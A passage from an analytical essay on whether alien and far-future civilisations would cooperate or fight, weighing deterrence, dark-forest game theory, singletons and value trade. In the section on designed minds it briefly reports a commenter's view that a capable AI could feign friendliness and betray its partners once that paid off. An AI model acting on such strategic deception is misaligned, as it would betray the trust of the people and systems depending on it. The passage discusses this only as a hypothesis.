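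Finally, resources are vast but finite. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and for a long time it should be easier to settle an empty system than to seize an occupied one, so civilisations would at first have more reason to ignore each other than to fight. But a civilisation that doubled its number of stars every century would need all 100 billion within 3,700 years, while light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. It couldn't keep growing that fast, because it would run out of stars within reach long before it had settled the whole galaxy.

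### Could an attacker get away with it?

Korhonen argues that four things must go right for an attacker to escape punishment. It has to find everything the victim could use to hit back, hit those targets hard enough, and destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good. And no third civilisation must be both able and willing to punish it. If the attacker is 95% sure of each, its chance of being punished is

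1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> = 0.185

or nearly one in five. If it is only 90% sure of each, the chance is about one in three. Korhonen thinks this should be enough to deter most attackers, since strategists have assumed that the threat of losing ten cities would deter the United States or Russia.

An attacker would find it hard to be even 90% sure, partly because its information would be old. Observers 200 light years away now see the Earth of 1826. If they sent a fleet today at nearly the speed of light, it would arrive in 2226, when humans might have colonies and weapons that the observers had not planned for. A civilisation that looks primitive might also be a decoy. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century captain who sees the sailing boats at a modern seaside resort and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear.

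Survivors are another problem for an attacker. If 5,000 people lived through an attack and their numbers grew by 1% a year, there would be seven billion of them after about 1,400 years. Korhonen's figure of about 700 years would need growth of 2%, but either period is short for an attacker that wants permanent safety.

The attacker can't easily avoid these problems by choosing a closer or more distant victim. If civilisations are far apart, the victim has centuries to prepare before the fleet arrives. If they are close together, many others will probably witness the attack, and some may decide that a civilisation that exterminates its neighbours is too dangerous to live near.

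Korhonen's estimate of one in five may be too high because it treats the four failures as independent, and poor intelligence could cause all of them at once. If they always happened together, the risk would be only 5%. Survivors might also hide rather than retaliate. And the attacker should compare the risk of attacking with the risk of doing nothing. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that its neighbour will one day destroy it, it may prefer to risk a 19% chance of punishment. Some American planners reasoned this way in 1954, when a study group told President Eisenhower that the United States should consider provoking a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs, but Eisenhower did not do so.

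The argument also applies only to attacks on civilisations that might someday hit back. Korhonen thinks nobody would bother to destroy a harmless species, but he accepts that some aliens might consider doing so a sacred duty.

### Would they want more than they have?

Vallstrom (2024) argues in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that rich civilisations have little to gain by taking more. In studies, people's well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of their income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of well-being. Someone who already has plenty loses little by sharing, and may get help in return later.

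Suppose stars work the same way, with each doubling equally valuable, and a civilisation with 1,000 stars considers a war to gain one more. The extra star would be worth about 0.0014 of a doubling, while losing half its stars would cancel a full doubling. The war would be worth fighting only if the chance of such a loss was below about one in 700.

This is a good reason for contented people not to start wars, but it depends on what they want. A thousand stars could support a thousand times as many people as one star, all equally happy. A civilisation that wants as many happy people as possible would therefore value its thousandth star as much as its first. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that aliens who value all life equally might destroy us if they could support more lives with our resources. Vallstrom's evidence is also mixed. In experiments he cites, people who decide how to split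 money with a stranger give away a smaller share as the sum grows.

A different argument is that rapid expansion doesn't last. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) try to explain why we see no sign that any civilisation has spread across the galaxy, when one could do so in 1 to 100 million years and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. They suggest that rapid growth exhausts the resources it depends on, so fast expanders either slow down or collapse. Baum and colleagues (2011) infer that any aliens we meet will probably be old, slow-growing and used to living sustainably, with no need for the Earth.

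There are several difficulties with this:

- **Collapses need not stop the spread.** *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that many civilisations on Earth have collapsed without ending humanity's growth. If every colony founds two others before it collapses, there will be 1,024 living colonies after ten generations, even though every earlier one has failed.
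- **The main human example is doubtful.** Haqq-Misra and Baum cite Easter Island, whose people supposedly ruined their environment and then died in large numbers. In 2024, geneticists who studied ancient DNA from the island found no sign of such a crash before Europeans arrived.
- **Living within one's means is different from being peaceful.** Haqq-Misra and Baum's example of a slow-growing people is the !Kung, who had a high homicide rate.

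Baum and colleagues recognise part of the last problem. They describe a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which grows as fast as it can without collapsing and would probably consume the Earth's resources. They also suggest that careful, long-lived aliens might see humanity's rapid growth as a danger to everyone else and destroy us before we spread too far to be stopped.

Vallstrom rejects the idea that most civilisations ruin their environments. He thinks that avoiding such ruin is a problem of cooperation, and that evolution tends to solve such problems. His argument for peaceful aliens assumes that reckless civilisations are rare, so it partly conflicts with the argument that they are common but die out.

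### A league of peaceful planets

Borisenko makes the most optimistic argument. A planet that founds colonies around other stars will soon lose control of them. Because the colonies could attack it, the planet has to learn to live with them as equals. Planets that cooperate can defend each other, so they outlast aggressors, and over about a billion years their network fills the galaxy. Borisenko concludes that there is almost certainly a friendly civilisation within 100 light years of us.

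| Step in the argument | Support for it |
|---|---|
| **Colonies escape their home planet's control** | Likely, given the distances |
| **Hostile civilisations keep appearing, so nobody survives alone for long** | An assumption |
| **Cooperators can defend each other** | Borisenko credits Korhonen with showing this, but Korhonen doubts that help could arrive in time |
| **Members of the network are honest** | An assumption, made because the network could not work otherwise |
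| **There are no shared resources to fight over** | An inference from the cost of travel |
| **Hostile civilisations are rare** | True only if cooperation has the advantage that Borisenko gives it |

The third step is the most important. Borisenko expects the nearest friendly planet to be about 30 light years away. If that planet were attacked, its call for help would take 30 years to reach us, and ships travelling at half the speed of light would take another 60 to get there. Help would arrive 90 years after the call, too late to save the victim, though allies could still punish the aggressor. The threat of punishment might prevent the attack, but punishing an aggressor is dangerous, and each ally would rather leave it to another.

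Honesty is also harder to ensure than Borisenko suggests. The network may depend on its members telling the truth, but they can't inspect each other's planets, so a liar could go undetected for centuries.

The network might not seem peaceful to outsiders. In Borisenko's account, one of its reasons to expand is to reduce the number of empty planets where hostile civilisations could evolve. Its members would then be cooperating with each other while taking planets that others might have used.

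### The dark forest

Civilisations might have reason to fight if natural selection operates between planets, as Kent proposes it may. If predators destroy conspicuous species, those that remain will mostly be quiet, whether through caution or luck. Even a species that would rather hide might attack a noisy neighbour, since the noise could draw predators to both. Some species might also be hostile by nature. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow suggests in Cato Unbound that if intelligence evolved through a long struggle with a rival species, the winner might regard peace with aliens as insane.

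Kent sees a problem with his own idea. A predator that destroys a conspicuous species may reveal itself to a stronger one. If this risk deters every predator, conspicuous species are safe. He expects a mixture of strategies and says nobody can yet tell which would be most common.

The best-known version of the fear comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters who shoot at any sound. In the novel, even a civilisation that isn't cruel has reason to attack, because it can't tell what a stranger intends, and waiting to find out is dangerous when a weak civilisation might become a strong one within a few centuries.

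We can model this as a game in which two civilisations discover each other and each must either strike or hold back without knowing what the other will do.

| | Civilisation B holds back | Civilisation B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilisation A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **Civilisation A strikes** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, raiding was always better for a selfish town, but here each side does best to hold back if the other does, so peace can last once both expect it. However, a side that holds back loses everything if the other strikes. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* to A and striking is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so A should hold back only if *q* is above two thirds.

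This can turn peaceful civilisations into attackers. Suppose 40% of civilisations would strike in any case. The rest would prefer peace, but their chance of meeting another that holds back is at most 60%, which is too low to justify the risk of holding back themselves. So all of them strike, though most would rather not. Philosophers call this a Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would attack each other out of fear. If only 30% were hostile, the others could safely hold back, as long as they expected each other to do so.

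Two effects of distance move this threshold in opposite directions. If smaller gains from trade reduce the value of mutual peace to 8.5, A needs to be 89% confident in B. If Korhonen is right that an attacker has a 19% chance of disastrous punishment, striking a civilisation that holds back is worth about 6.5 instead of 8, which on its own lowers the original threshold to 53%. With both changes, the threshold returns to about two thirds.

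Sudden growth makes matters worse by creating a commitment problem, because a weak civilisation can't credibly promise to stay harmless once it is strong. Civilisations around different stars also can't be sure which of them is growing faster, whereas on Earth the side that is falling behind usually knows it.

The game leaves out every civilisation except the players. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of this decision and found that ten assume the players already know who all the others are. In Dam's model, a civilisation wants to survive as long as possible but can never be sure it has found every civilisation nearby.

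In Dam's example, a neighbour is certain to keep attacking, with a 99% chance of success each time. Over three periods, a civilisation can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 if it strikes first and 1.91 if it does nothing. But a hidden third party might destroy the neighbour anyway, then help the civilisation if it had done nothing or attack it if it had struck first. Striking first is the better choice only if the civilisation puts the chance that a hidden party will act at 44.5% or less, whatever else it believes. If it looks 200 periods beyond the first, that limit falls to 3.9%.

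The limit is below 50% for every possible choice, including cooperation, so Dam's result doesn't support trusting strangers, but it does undermine the confident claim that any rational civilisation must shoot first. The philosophers Karim Jebari and Andrea Asker, whose 2024 paper Dam summarises, are more hopeful. They argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist and that something has stopped them from attacking each other.

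Oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has been a visible sign of life for about two billion years, and nobody has destroyed the planet. This is some evidence against hunters who destroy every planet where they detect life. As with nuclear war, though, we could not have observed the planet's destruction, and hunters who fear only technology would have had no reason to come until recently.

### Would settling space create enemies?

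The same fears could arise between groups of humans. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlements across the solar system would become separate and hostile powers. Anyone able to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also use them as weapons against it.

In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) concludes that spreading into space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. According to a summary of the argument in SelfAwarePatterns' *The real issues with colonizing space* (2019), settlers would evolve into different species, which might come to distrust and eventually try to destroy each other. In an academic article quoted by the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Torres calls every second of delay in colonising space "immensely desirable".

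In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replied that the danger of vast suffering in space deserves attention, but called Torres's Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He worries more that people will take such arguments too seriously and prevent their descendants from flourishing.

Much of this disagreement depends on how far settlements can reach. A thousand settlements make 499,500 pairs of possible enemies. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance of war each year, a war would break out about every two years. But if each settlement could attack only its six nearest neighbours, only 3,000 pairs could fight, and a war would break out about every 330 years. Most such wars would also leave the other settlements intact, whereas a war on a single inhabited planet could threaten everybody.

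SelfAwarePatterns notes that early colonies would depend on Earth for many vital supplies. They would have strong reasons not to attack Earth, but they also wouldn't survive its destruction. The danger Torres describes and the safety settlers hope for would therefore both arrive once colonies could survive without Earth. Delay would be worthwhile if people used the time to work out how independent settlements could keep the peace, but delay alone won't secure peace.

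### How many civilisations are hostile?

Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, estimates that our galaxy contains 0.22 such civilisations. He found that 51 countries had invaded another between 1915 and 2022, and used their record to estimate a 0.026% probability that humanity today would invade an inhabited planet, with an upper limit of 0.028%. Invasions have become 1.15% less frequent each year over the last half-century. Caballero extended that decline for another 260 years, until humans use about 300 times as much energy as now and might be able to travel to nearby stars. This lowered the probability to 0.0014%. He multiplied that by 15,785, an upper estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy, to get 0.22.

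Caballero got the 0.026% by multiplying each country's share of all invasions by its share of the world's military spending, adding up the results and dividing by 195 countries. This is not really the probability of an invasion, because it would be the same if every country had invaded twice as often. A more natural starting point is that 51 of 195 countries, or 26%, invaded another country in about a century. That is a thousand times higher and, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, gives about 200 hostile civilisations instead of 0.22.

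I would not trust that number either. A trend over 50 years can't support a forecast for the next 260, especially when researchers still disagree about whether war has declined at all. Nobody knows whether our galaxy has 15,785 civilisations or one. Countries on Earth also invade neighbours they can reach in days, often over a border or a government, so we can't tell from their record how they would treat another species that they could reach only after decades of travel.

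Caballero also calculates that a message sent to a habitable planet has a 0.000000055% chance of reaching a hostile civilisation, and compares this with the yearly risk from a giant asteroid. The chance is tiny mainly because he assumes that nearly all habitable planets have nobody on them. But as Kent had already explained, a message is pointless if nobody is there to receive it, so the relevant risk is the chance that its recipients would harm us if they do exist.

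### Three physical facts that would decide it

Whether civilisations in space have reason to fight depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. A planet can't move out of the way of a projectile, and a tonne of metal at 99% of the speed of light would strike with 20 times the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons. An approaching ship, by contrast, could keep changing course to make itself hard to hit. If everyone lives on planets, whoever strikes first may win outright. But if people live in thousands of scattered habitats, an attacker has to find every one, because any survivors can hit back, much as missile submarines could in the Cold War. Korhonen thinks humanity could have its first permanent foothold in space within 100 to 200 years.

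The second is what civilisations can detect. If they can find each other and trace an attack to its source, surprise attacks are difficult and Korhonen's deterrence should work. The dark forest is most plausible if planets are easy to find but weapons are not, since an attacker could then strike without anyone knowing whom to punish. If civilisations can't find each other, they can't fight or trade.

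The third is how fast civilisations can expand. Suppose one starts spreading towards us from 1,000 light years away at a tenth of the speed of light. We could see it start 9,000 years before it arrived, which is long enough to prepare, negotiate or settle other systems ourselves. If it spread at nine tenths of the speed of light, we would have 111 years. Fast expansion would also use up the empty space between civilisations sooner, and that space gives them the easiest way to avoid a fight.

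## Do the forces that favoured cooperation survive in a very advanced civilisation?

Physics limits what a civilisation can do to its neighbours, but how it treats them also depends on what made it cooperative. On Earth, at least four conditions helped. Groups competed, so those that cooperated poorly either copied the ones that cooperated well or lost ground to them. People needed each other's labour and goods. Few groups were strong enough to ignore everyone else for long. And people had inherited feelings, such as loyalty and anger at cheats, which let them cooperate without working out each time whether they would benefit.

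A civilisation thousands of years ahead of ours might have lost any of the forces that favoured cooperation. Much depends on whether one power controls it or many powers compete within it.

| Condition | One power in control | Many competing powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival groups** | Gone | Still there |
| **Needing each other** | Weak if machines do the work | Weak between stars, stronger between close neighbours |
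| **Rough equality of power** | Gone | Lasts only if nobody pulls far ahead |
| **Human psychology** | The ruling power could redesign it | Competition could reshape it |

The second condition may disappear first. The Mesoamerican rulers who lived off their own people's food and labour had to keep those people reasonably content. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may have spread partly because societies that held them did better economically. If so, the trend could end once machines leave human labour with no economic value. A ruler whose machines farm, build and fight could survive without the support of any of his subjects.

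### Would designed minds be sociable?

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) doubts that kindness and honesty are unique to humans. He argues that cooperation benefits those who do it, so evolution produced friendship in many animals, along with the anger that makes them punish cheats. Many AI systems competing with each other might develop something similar. He thinks this would require them to have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with each other, communicate well, and remember who cheated.

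Another of his conditions is that the minds mustn't be too good at calculating. He thinks "thou shalt not steal" is a rule of thumb for people who can't tell which thefts would go unpunished. Suppose a thief gains 5 from a theft but loses 20 if caught. Someone who knows only that half of all thieves get caught expects to lose 5 on each theft, and so never steals. A mind that could identify the rare thefts with a 1% chance of getting caught would expect to gain 4.8 from each.

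A commenter in *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, an online discussion of the talk, makes the related objection that a capable enough AI could work out when to act friendly, curious or angry without having those feelings, much as it could work out quantum mechanics. Its partners might not notice the difference until the AI found it worthwhile to betray them.

Designed minds could also be easier to trust than people. Millidge suggests that AIs might read each other's thoughts directly, which would make deception very hard. In the bargaining model of war, this would remove the risk of one side misjudging what the other would accept. But minds could refuse to be read unless they were forced, so the strong might read the minds of the weak while keeping their own closed.

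### With no rivals left

The clearest case of a civilisation without rivals is a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says this agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its territory, including taxes. The agency could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody enforces. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

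Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will probably eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. One of his reasons is that societies have already grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. But if competition between groups helped make large societies cooperative, a singleton would remove one of the forces that favoured cooperation.

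A singleton could do a lot of good. It could stop arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble to colonise space, and change which traits spread through its population. But a cruel singleton would not face the usual limits on cruel states. Its subjects couldn't flee abroad, no neighbour could invade, and reformers would have no happier country to point to.

Suppose that in each century a tenth of the decently governed states turn cruel and half of the cruel ones recover. In the long run, about a sixth of all states will be cruel. A singleton might have only a 1% chance of turning cruel each century. But if it could never recover, there would be a 63% chance that it was cruel after 10,000 years.

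The same permanence would help if the singleton were decent and could make sure it stayed that way. Its conduct would depend on the values of whoever controlled it, and history gives little reason to assume that the kindest candidates would gain control. A singleton could arise through conquest as easily as through peaceful negotiation, and perhaps more easily.

Perhaps a power with no enemies and vast wealth could be kind at little sacrifice to itself, as India can leave the Sentinelese alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this argument seriously. People benefit less and less from spending more on themselves, so even someone with weak altruistic feelings might give away most of an enormous fortune. Today's billionaires offer little support for this. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion. Some selfish desires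 also have no natural limit, such as wanting a shrine to oneself in every galaxy.

### Does selection favour patience?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that the ruthless need not win when many powers compete. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) reconstructs his argument and disputes every step. The paper was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing extreme suffering.

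Christiano notes that animals can't plan for the distant future or pass on their goals exactly, so evolution gave them immediate desires that led them to survive and breed. Beings that could do both would be different, because anyone who cares what happens in a thousand years has reason to survive, save and defend themselves now, whatever they eventually want. People who hope to fill the galaxy with happy families and people who hope to fill it with statues would act alike until late in the process, when they began to spend what they had saved.

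Christiano wrote that "what natural selection selects for is patience." On this view, competition removes those who don't care about the distant future at all, but it doesn't choose between the families and the statues.

If patient people start with 1% of all wealth and save enough for it to grow by 3% a year, while everyone else's grows by 1%, they will own half of all wealth after about 234 years. Christiano thinks people's hopes for the distant future are mostly altruistic and fairly close to his own, so a world run by the patient should be fairly good.

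Crawford objects that fanatics can be patient too. He models the spread of values with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>i</sub>(*f*<sub>i</sub> − *f̄*)

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a group's share of the population, *f*<sub>i</sub> is how fast its values spread, and *f̄* is the average for everybody. A group's share grows whenever its values spread faster than average. In one of his examples, the values of patient people who share Christiano's outlook spread at a rate of 1.5, those of a fanatical group at 1.8, and everyone else's at 1. The equation then gives these shares:

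| Time | Patient altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| **5** | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| **8** | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| **20** | 1% | 99% | Almost none |

The altruists' share at first rises twentyfold, then collapses because the average rate has risen above their own. Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. But fanatical movements have often spread quickly in frightening times, and nobody knows which group would do best over the long run.

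He also points out that a larger group isn't necessarily more powerful. Fanatics may be more willing to seize control by force, while altruists may be better at compromise and have more accurate beliefs. Altruists who worry about the distant future also have good reasons to avoid drastic, irreversible steps. Someone who cares only about the next few years lacks those reasons for caution, but can still change the future enormously by reshaping institutions for personal gain.

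Crawford thinks we have no sound way to estimate the probability that the future will be good, but he doesn't conclude that it will be bad. His view seems right for the model, because the result depends almost entirely on rates that nobody can measure.

Patient people also need time to gain influence, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people may make lasting decisions about the future before then. In the savings example, the patient own only 2.6% of all wealth after 50 years. If somebody founds a permanent singleton at that point, the wealth the patient would gain from the next two centuries of compound interest will come too late to affect the outcome.

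### Or does it favour whatever reproduces?

In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson makes the bleaker prediction that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply and consciously want more descendants. Anyone who spends resources on something else leaves fewer successors like themselves.

Suppose two civilisations start equally rich. One reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its growth helping outsiders and so grows by 2.7%. After 1,000 years, the generous one owns about 5% of their combined wealth.

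Christiano would answer that the generous civilisation should save now and help later. But competition may never end, and if the civilisation has to behave exactly like a selfish rival to keep up, its good intentions won't help or protect its neighbours.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes cases where waiting wouldn't work either. He imagines "locusts" that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, and might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A civilisation that wanted to use the galaxy, even just to make paperclips, couldn't copy them without destroying what it was competing for.

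Carlsmith distinguishes this from an ordinary arms race, in which both sides would prefer to spend less and a treaty can help both. Locusts have no interest in a treaty, because they like growing and arming. The remaining answer is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to limit how fast they can grow. This might require something close to a singleton, which he also finds frightening.

Hanson thinks even a world government would not escape selection. Evolution would favour people who were good at gaining influence over a democratic government or at pleasing a dictator. He thinks the only way out is to stop evolution altogether. He expects that a civilisation that did this would risk slow decay, and would escape selection only until it met aliens who had kept evolving.

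If Hanson is right, the cooperation at risk is help that takes more from the helper than it ever brings back, which is the kind a powerless neighbour would depend on. His prediction doesn't mean that our descendants would be aggressive. The Hutterites have multiplied very successfully without attacking anyone, and partners who trade or defend each other may both end up with more descendants.

### Anybody and everybody

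Competition can preserve variety instead of producing a single ruthless winner. Millidge gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely for the same sunlight in much the same water yet remain enormously varied. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in exploiting or resisting it, which reduces its advantage.

Coalitions can have the same effect among powers that plan. As Millidge points out, being stronger than any single rival is far from being stronger than all of them combined. A power with 30% of all military strength can beat any one of seven others with 10% each, but if those seven unite, they have more than twice its strength.

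But the seven have to unite in time. If the leader doubles its strength every ten years while the others stand still, and they need 30 years to agree, they will face a rival with 240 units of strength against their 70. Neighbours within one solar system could probably unite faster than that. Civilisations 200 light years apart could not even exchange messages in 30 years.

### Cooperating without agreeing

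Shared values are neither necessary for civilisations to cooperate nor enough to guarantee peace. Francis I of France reportedly joked that he and his rival Charles V agreed completely, since they both wanted Milan.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that advanced civilisations would converge on one set of values, even with superintelligent advisers. Small differences in values could grow as civilisations advance, just as people who set off from the same place in different directions can end up far apart if they walk long enough. Some past agreement also came from pressure rather than persuasion. The Mormon Church, for example, officially gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a new revelation after years of pressure from the American government.

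They place more hope in trade between people with different values. Suppose two groups have to divide 100 galaxies. One wants a comfortable life for its people in the Milky Way and cares little about the rest, while the other wants as many happy beings as possible, wherever they live. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the other 99 galaxies, both get nearly everything they want.

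If both groups want as many galaxies as they can get, for purposes that can't be combined, an equal split may still be better than war, but each would get twice as much by taking everything. Similar values can make trade harder. People who want bliss and people who want wisdom might agree to build a society with plenty of both, but two religions that each want the whole galaxy to worship their own god have little to offer each other.

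Better technology could make such deals easier to keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence might make contracts that nobody can break. These would largely solve the commitment problem between a declining power and a rising one, because the rising power could bind itself today to respect the settlement later. Civilisations on different planets might then live in peace even if they could not trust each other.

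Unbreakable commitments would also make threats more believable. Suppose Bob has resources worth 50 to him and cares deeply about animals, and Alice doesn't. Using resources worth 1 to her, Alice could mistreat enough animals that Bob would count it as a loss of 40. She commits to doing this unless he gives her resources worth 30. Bob is left with 20 if he hands them over and 10 if he refuses, so he hands them over.

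If Bob had first committed himself to ignoring all threats, Alice would have had nothing to gain by making one. But if both commit themselves, she carries out the threat and he loses the 40. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy much of the future's value, since terrible things may take fewer resources to make than wonderful ones. They aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that banned such threats.

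Trade is also limited because those with nothing to offer can't bargain for themselves, as Hume would have recognised. Many groups won better treatment by protesting or going on strike, but chickens can't do either, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people could design digital minds that never complain. Such beings would need someone who cares about them and has enough influence to bargain for their protection. If only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them will care.

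### Rules among advanced civilisations

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that the most powerful civilisations may already share rules of conduct. Bostrom defines the cosmic host as whoever's preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale, which might include civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, or a god. He thinks the host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, and that humanity should build AI that would be a good member of the host's society.

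He describes several ways common rules could arise. Advanced societies might come to want similar things as they developed. Those in contact might work out rules, as countries do. Those too far apart to communicate might still predict each other's choices and take them into account.

The two towns in the prisoner's dilemma show how the last idea could work. Suppose each town knows that the other reasons much as it does, so that whatever it decides, the other will decide the same with probability *p*. A town that keeps the peace has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and one that raids has an expected payoff of *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Keeping the peace is at least as good as raiding if *p* is 5/7 (about 71%) or more, even if the towns meet only once and never speak.

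Many philosophers would reject this calculation because one town's decision doesn't cause the other's. They would say that each town should raid, whatever it expects the other to do. The calculation also works only for minds that reason very much alike. Aliens with different bodies, histories and ways of thinking might fall far below 71%, and neither side could easily check whether they did.

Bostrom accepts that the host's members might instead be indifferent to each other or in conflict. He argues that the limited agreement between societies so far is only weak evidence against future agreement, because technology will change so much. This is fair, but the same reasoning weakens any argument for future agreement based on past agreement. Nobody has detected the host or any of its rules, so his proposal is more useful as a list of possibilities than as a forecast.

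Even if there are rules, weaker civilisations may not like them. If one civilisation can easily impose its wishes on all the others, its rules are simply orders. Bostrom mentions that more powerful civilisations might have more votes, and he doesn't claim that the result would match our idea of fairness. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets was a real rule, but it didn't cover the colonial wars of the countries that agreed to it.

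He does identify one trait that should make a newcomer easier to live with, namely wants that it can satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. A civilisation that has the same preference has little reason to gamble on conquest, even if its values are otherwise very strange.

### Is human history a fair guide?

The astronomer Christiaan Huygens wrote a book about life on other planets, published posthumously in 1698. He took dark spots on Jupiter for clouds, then reasoned from clouds to rain, from rain to plants and animals, and from there to rational beings with houses, wars, trade and telescopes. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning recounts his argument in *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), a paper about how scientists who search for aliens use human history.

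She finds that they tend to extrapolate more boldly than historians, and often rely on a single human example instead of comparing many. Some choose the milestones that suit their theory, draw a curve through them, and treat the curve as evidence. A graph of past events doesn't explain why they happened, so we can't tell from it whether the trend will continue.

One of Denning's examples is Guillermo Lemarchand's attempt to measure humanity's "technological adolescence", the dangerous period that SETI writers expect civilisations to outgrow. He used trends in population, war and the spread of democracy to estimate that ours began after the Second World War and may end after the middle of this century. From this he inferred that civilisations able to send signals between the stars last at least 150 to 200 years on average. Denning objects that adolescence is a metaphor from human biology,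 and that other species might not develop radio telescopes and nuclear weapons at about the same time, as we happened to. She also finds it odd to measure a stage of alien history in Earth years.

Denning doesn't think astronomers should leave the subject to anthropologists, since nobody is an expert on aliens. But she notes that human societies show no uniform tendency to develop more complex technology. Many groups lived well by hunting and gathering until outsiders forced them to change. If technological progress isn't universal even on Earth, it is hard to be confident about extrapolating from it to very advanced civilisations.

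There is also very little independent evidence. People across Eurasia have exchanged ideas, traded and fought for thousands of years, and the Industrial Revolution happened once and then spread, so for some purposes all of human history is a single case. Suppose someone starts out treating every possible share of cooperative civilisations among advanced ones as equally likely, then learns of one advanced civilisation that is cooperative. Their best estimate of the share rises from one half to two thirds, but they should still give only a 90% chance that it lies between 22% and 97%. Even this calculation favours the optimistic view, because it counts humanity as both advanced and cooperative.

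The industrial part of the record is only about 250 years long. Carlsmith raises the same problem with the view that free societies will always outcompete dictatorships because they have done well for the past century. A hundred years of data covers only a few of the political systems that people have tried, let alone those that future technology might allow.

The choice of comparison can then settle the answer. The criticalmaas essay refers to the game of "reference class tennis", in which people argue over which past cases a new technology resembles. It can be played with aliens too:

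| Comparison | How the stronger side behaved |
|---|---|
| **Rich democracies with each other since 1945** | Traded and kept the peace |
| **European empires with weaker peoples before 1900** | Often conquered or enslaved them |
| **India with the Sentinelese today** | Left them alone |
| **Humans with chickens** | Bred and killed them by the billion |

None of these is obviously right. Someone who counts only modern democracies as advanced will find that advanced societies rarely fight each other, but that definition comes close to assuming the answer. The criticalmaas essay warns against similar circular reasoning in the history of technology. If "civilisation" means a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, then all civilisations will have them by definition. The essay recommends including unusual cases and then arguing about how much weight each deserves.

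Some of the forces that favoured cooperation in human history should apply more widely than others. Any two powers that can hurt each other, expect to meet again and can tell who cheated have a reason to keep the peace, whether they are medieval towns or planets. The spread of democracy since 1800 depended on schools, factories, newspapers and the outcome of two world wars, so we have no particular reason to expect it in a civilisation around another star.
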